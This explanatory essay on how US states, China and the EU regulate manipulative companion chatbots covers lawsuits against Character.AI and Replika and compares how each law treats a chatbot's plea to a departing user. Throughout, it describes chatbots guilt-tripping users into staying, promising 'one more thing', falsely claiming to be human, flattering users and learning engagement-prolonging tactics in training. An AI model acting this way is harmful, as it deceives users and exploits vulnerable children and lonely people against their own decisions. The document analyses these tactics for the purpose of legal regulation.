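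Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly because of its inadequate age checks. The case concerned the company's handling of personal data, so the authority didn't need to decide whether Replika had manipulated anyone. In the United States, campaigners filed a complaint asking the FTC to act against Replika for deceptive marketing and for encouraging emotional dependence. No FTC penalty appears to have followed.

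American states have also sued Character.AI. Kentucky sued the company and its two founders in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state accuses them of marketing the app as safe while it exposed children to sexual content, self-harm material and "psychological manipulation". The state also alleges that the company collected children's data without their parents' consent, and seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these allegations.

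Pennsylvania sued on a narrower ground. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, asks a court to stop Character.AI from practising medicine without a licence. The state's law doesn't require proof of injury to any individual, so it bans the conduct itself, like the FCC's policy on subliminal messages. It would apply to an unlicensed chatbot doctor even if the advice were excellent, but it wouldn't cover a companion chatbot that only begged a user not to leave.

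| Proceeding | Main ground | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia, Florida | Defective design, negligence, deceptive practices | Most claims survived an early challenge, then a settlement |
| Italian authority, Replika | Data protection | €5 million fine |
| Complaint to the FTC, Replika | Deceptive and unfair practices | No known penalty |
| Kentucky, Character.AI | Misleading safety claims, children's data | No known ruling |
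| Pennsylvania, Character.AI | Unlicensed practice of medicine | No known ruling |

None of these grounds requires proof that users were unaware of an influence. Deception comes closest, since people who believe a false claim don't know that it is false. But a state can usually prove what a company advertised, and that the advertising was likely to mislead people, without examining any user's state of mind.

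When the legal academic Andelka Phillips asked chatbots on Character.AI in November 2026 whether they were human, one answered "Yes, I am", and a chatbot playing Oscar Wilde told her that he was "quite human" (Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*). These false statements are easy to document, but it would be harder to show that they deceived anyone. A user talking to Oscar Wilde presumably knows that he is dead, although a lonely teenager talking to an invented character might be less sure whether it is human.

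Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. They wrote that the company had marketed its chatbots as harmless "despite knowing" of serious risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI had restricted what minors could do on the app, but the restrictions were voluntary, so the states worried that a buyer could lift them.

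The attorneys general also wanted to protect users' conversations. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of the data. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to the court's approval, and that the sale would not include the data of users under 18. Excluding that data protects the children's privacy, but their conversations are also the best evidence of what the chatbots did. A court could protect both the children's privacy and the evidence by having someone independent preserve the relevant records under seal.

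### Aware but unable to resist

Recital 29 describes people who are aware of a technique but can't resist it, which seems to fit companion chatbots better than the word "subliminal" does. Someone can know that a companion is software, recognise a guilt trip and still stay in the conversation. The cases against Character.AI and Replika haven't tested this part of EU law, but Garcia's son and the Belgian man could both have known they were talking with a machine and been just as attached to it.

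The words fit less well with the rest of Article 5(1)(a), which requires the technique to impair people's ability to make an *informed* decision. A user who knows what the companion is doing may be well informed and still unable to act on a decision to stop. The Commission partly closes this gap in the Guidelines by referring to "informed and autonomous decisions". A company could object that the legislators wrote only "informed", and the Court of Justice would have to decide whether the recital justifies the broader reading.

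The company's other argument would be that many people leave. In the farewell experiment, even the most effective tactic kept people in the chat for less than two minutes on average, and those who replied mostly repeated that they were going. This argument is strong if the ban covers only tactics that are impossible to resist. But people with a gambling disorder also leave the casino, and doctors look for signs such as repeated failed attempts to cut down. An authority could look for the same signs in chatbot users.

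For instance, an app could let users set a limit of 30 minutes a night, then randomly give them either a neutral goodbye or the promise of "one more thing". Suppose they exceeded their limit on 20% of nights with the neutral goodbye and on 45% with the promise. Because the users chose the limit themselves, the difference would show that the tactic often defeated a decision they had already made. It wouldn't prove that anyone was unable to resist, because the same users kept to their limit on most nights.

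The average could again hide a large effect on a small group. If 5% of users exceeded their limit almost every night with the promise but rarely without it, an authority would have much better evidence that those users couldn't control the promise's effect on them. The evidence would be stronger still if they had also deleted and reinstalled the app, or asked the companion to stop and then carried on talking.

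Some people would set a limit without really caring about it, so the authority could ask them the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed past it. If most were, the app had probably offered them something they wanted. If they regretted it and exceeded the limit again that night, the company could hardly defend itself by pointing out that they had eventually said goodnight.

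## Other ways to draft the ban: US states, China and the EU's 2026 amendment

Suppose a companion app answers a user's goodnight with "Please don't leave me, I'll be so lonely." Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority would have to prove that pleas like this impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and were reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Lawmakers in several American states and in China have written rules on manipulative AI that depend mainly on what the company intended or what the chatbot did, and not on what the user was conscious of.

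### Texas and the company's intent

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's *Business and Commerce Code* now bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes.

This means the state doesn't have to prove causation. A company can break the rule even if every user ignores the encouragement, and the encouragement can be completely open. If a system prompt told a chatbot to talk unhappy users into hurting themselves, that prompt would be most of the evidence the state needed.

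Hardly any company would write such a prompt, though, and a chatbot can learn harmful behaviour without one. The European Commission deals with this problem by attributing a purpose to the AI system itself. That is harder in Texas, where the rule covers how a *person* develops or deploys a system. Knowing that a chatbot encourages suicide isn't the same as aiming for it to do so, although the state could argue that a company which knew this and kept the chatbot running had adopted that aim.

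The plea to a departing user is outside the rule, because staying online is not self-harm, violence or crime. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as introduced, might have covered some related behaviour. It had a separate section on manipulation that circumvents "informed decision-making", which would have barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices. The legislature left that section out of the final law.

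Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask what a system is for and which metrics the company uses to judge its performance. The metrics could be revealing if the company judges the system by how long conversations last. But the company then has 60 days to fix a violation, and the attorney general can't sue if it does so and documents the changes. The penalty for a violation that a court considers impossible to fix is $80,000 to $200,000.

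A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own testing. Oddly, the defence as worded doesn't require the company to have acted on what it found.

### Washington's list of tactics

Washington State's governor signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*. The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" if they know a user is under 18 or direct their chatbot at minors.

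The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version the state's House passed, lists eight such techniques. One is "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account. Others include building romantic bonds, encouraging minors to keep things from their parents, and presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship. *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, by the law firm Hunton, describes the enacted law's duty in nearly the same words. Oregon has also restricted these techniques, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains.

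The plea to a departing user fits the first of these descriptions almost exactly. An investigator could register test accounts as belonging to 15-year-olds, say goodnight repeatedly and read the replies. If the chatbot pleaded in 2% of cases, 200 goodnights would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one plea. Nobody would have to establish whether a child noticed the tactic or stayed because of it.

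But one plea wouldn't prove a breach, because the company only has to take reasonable measures. The law sets no acceptable rate. A company whose chatbot used to plead in 30% of cases could argue that cutting the rate to 2% shows how well its measures work.

The promise of "one more thing", the most effective tactic in the farewell study, is also harder to fit into the list because it doesn't simulate distress. An authority would probably have to rely on another item, which covers statements "designed to discourage taking breaks". The word "designed" raises the question of intent again, at least for a tactic the chatbot learned in training.

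Adults get much less protection. The company has to tell them that the chatbot isn't human and repeat this every three hours, but it can let the chatbot plead with them. The company also has a reason not to ask users their age, because the stricter rules apply only if it knows a user is a minor.

### California's list and its time limits

California's first companion chatbot law, passed in 2025, required disclosures and a protocol for users who mention suicide, but it didn't prohibit manipulative tactics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that year. It would have prohibited offering minors a companion that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Almost any language model is capable of such behaviour under enough pressure, so a strict reading of the bill could have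 prevented companies from offering minors any companion chatbot.

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a successor, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. The law's rules on what chatbots may do with children apply from 1 July 2027.

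The law lists 14 things that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The plea falls under at least one of them, because a chatbot may not claim to be "capable of emotion", and saying it will be lonely makes that claim. A chatbot also may not discourage a child from taking breaks. Unlike Washington's version, this item doesn't contain the word "designed", so it would cover "one more thing" more easily, if logging off counts as taking a break.

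Legislators rewrote the bill's flattery provision during drafting. A June version covered "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined as ones likely to have "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" a user's autonomy or choices. The final law instead covers excessive praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". In its analysis of the June version, the committee cited a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did.

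The final wording is much easier to apply, because someone can judge praise by reading the conversation, whereas the June wording would have required evidence of the likely effect on the user. But the final wording covers less, because a chatbot can agree with a child's terrible plan, or keep confirming that everything is hopeless, without praising anyone.

Adam's Law closes the gap that Washington's law leaves over users' ages. It requires a company either to determine users' ages by prescribed methods or to give everyone the protections meant for children. The list could therefore protect adults too, if a company chose not to check ages.

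It also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. The time limits apply whatever the chatbot says, so a new trick for keeping a child in the conversation can work only until the hour is up.

Public prosecutors can enforce the law without showing that a particular child came to harm. Children and parents can sue too, but only if a violation caused actual harm, so a bereaved family would face much the same argument about causation as the parents who sued Judas Priest. The family might have better evidence, though, because a company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must keep, for at least three years, the conversations that show the risk.

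New York also passed a chatbot law in 2025, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compares the New York and California laws with China's draft rules and argues that American law lets users shape their relationships with chatbots and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. This no longer describes the rules for children in Washington and California well, but it is still fairly accurate for adults.

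### China's rules on dependence and leaving

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots and work assistants are not covered unless they do this.

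One provision, which is close to an effect ban, prohibits providers from using emotional manipulation or similar means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft listed "algorithmic manipulation", misleading information and "emotional traps" as ways of inducing unreasonable decisions, but did not require harm to the user's rights and interests. The added requirement makes the final text harder to enforce, because a user who stays another five minutes after a chatbot pleads with them probably hasn't made a decision that harms their rights.

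Translators disagree about how much an authority has to prove under another provision, on dependence. In Latham & Watkins' version, the provision prohibits excessively catering to users, inducing dependence or addiction, *and* damaging their real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" before the last item, so excessive catering would be a breach by itself. A full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) also links the three, with the catering leading to dependence and damaging relationships. If the three are linked, an authority would need to know something about the user's life outside the app, such as whether they had stopped seeing friends.

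The measures also prohibit providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The draft used the phrase "design goals", which the final text changed to "service goals". The new phrase fits a company that began with an innocent design and later started rewarding longer conversations. The test still depends on intent, so a company could reply that it aimed to satisfy customers and that the long conversations were incidental.

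The provision on leaving is much simpler. When a user asks to exit by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must promptly stop the service and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. The draft already prohibited obstruction, but the words about continuing the interaction are new and apply to users of any age.

Under this rule, a plea, a guilt trip and "one more thing" all count as continued interaction, so an investigator wouldn't have to decide which of them is manipulative. The main uncertainty is whether an ordinary "goodnight" counts as asking to exit. A company could say that its chatbot recognises only the word "exit", but if the chatbot answers "goodnight" with an emotional appeal, it has evidently recognised that the user is leaving.

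The rule needs an exception for emergencies, because an app should not close immediately when a user's goodbye sounds like a suicide note. A separate article requires providers to intervene when a user is clearly in danger, and a regulator would presumably give that duty priority.

China's final measures are stricter than the draft on children but looser on older people. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent, while the final text bans virtual partners and relatives for them outright. It also drops the draft's ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives.

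The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation harms someone's life or health. But the authorities can order a provider to stop offering a service, and app stores must check whether providers have completed safety assessments. These controls are more like the FCC's power over broadcasting licences than the EU's large fines.

Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were winding down tools for creating personalised companions. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) dates the shutdown to the day China's measures took effect, ten days after users received notice. It's not clear which provision led to the decision, but checking ages and assessing every custom character may have been too much trouble. Millions of users had formed relationships with these characters, so a rule against harmful dependence may also have ended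 harmless relationships.

### The EU's ban on intimate images

The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act added a ban that uses a different kind of test, though it doesn't concern persuasion. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In the European Parliament's summary, the second category covers images, video and audio of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented. Companies may not put such systems on the market without adequate technical safeguards.

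An authority has to consider what the system can produce and what the company did to prevent it. The ban can apply even if the person in the picture never saw it and nobody made a distorted decision. Consent does concern the person's wishes, but because it must be explicit, the company should be able to show that somebody gave it.

Texas has a rule on similar images, but it covers only systems developed or distributed "with the sole intent" of producing or distributing them. The rule would cover an app whose only function is to undress people in photographs, but hardly ever a general chatbot, which has many other uses. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X under a different law, after sexually explicit images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. A sole-intent test would be nearly useless against a tool like Grok, whereas the outcome of a safeguards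 test would depend on what X did to stop the tool making the images.

The same approach could work for companion chatbots, and Washington's duty to take reasonable measures is already similar. But the approach would be less precise for chatbots, because an explicit image is usually easy to recognise, while "I'll miss you" can be a pleasantry or a guilt trip depending on what came before it.

### The plea under each law

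| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover the plea? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Only with distortion and significant harm |
| Texas | In force | No |
| Washington | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the company knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | Yes, for children, and for adults if the company protects everyone instead of checking ages |
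| China | In force | Yes, at any age, if the user has asked to exit |
| EU, intimate images | In force | No |

Article 5(1)(a) is the only one of these provisions that uses the word "subliminal", and the word doesn't apply to the plea, because the user can read it. The two American laws that cover the plea describe the behaviour they are meant to stop, while China's provision specifies when the chatbot has to stop talking.

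### Whether designers can get around a list

The main objection to listing banned tactics is that companies will invent new ones, and some unlisted tactics may already exist. Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, told Washington legislators that the most powerful manipulative technique is for a chatbot to refer to itself in the first person, which the bill didn't prohibit (*HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*). He may be overstating its power, but a rule against "I" would be very easy to check. It would also affect many harmless sentences, so legislators may have left it out deliberately.

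A chatbot can learn a new tactic in training without anyone inventing it, as Williams and colleagues' travel chatbot did. If a company trained its companion chatbot not to plead but continued to reward long conversations, the chatbot could learn to prolong them by always adding one more thing. Everyone at the company could still sincerely believe they had complied with the list.

Washington's law partly addresses this by using the word "including". Its eight items are examples of manipulative engagement techniques, which the law describes more generally as those that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". A new tactic could meet that description, but so could being kind and remembering a user's birthday, so a court would probably want an unlisted tactic to resemble the listed ones. A company accused of using an unlisted tactic would also have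 a better argument that it had no warning.

California's list has no such opening, but the law separately requires companies to assess the risks to children and reasonably mitigate those they find. That duty could cover an unlisted tactic that foreseeably led to physical, financial or severe psychological harm. So for new tactics, California relies on a harm test like the EU's, except that the company must examine the risk before release and document what it did.

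In a paper on China's measures, Dong and Wang (2026) recommend combining a general definition with a list to clarify which services the rules cover. The same combination makes sense for tactics. A regulator could use the list for routine cases, where a few hundred test conversations would be enough, and save the general rule for cases that justify the expense of experts and experiments. The general rule would still be hard to enforce, but the regulator would need it less often.

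Lists can also prohibit too much. Washington's list includes prompting a user to return for emotional support. That would cover a cynical midnight notification, but perhaps also a chatbot telling a frightened child that they can come back and talk tomorrow. The requirement of reasonable measures leaves some room for common sense, though a cautious company might still remove the chatbot's reassurance.

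Rules like China's on leaving a conversation and California's on time limits are harder to evade because they don't depend on identifying tactics. But they work only where legislators can say in advance when a conversation should end. If a chatbot persuaded someone within the permitted hour to hand over their savings, neither rule would help.
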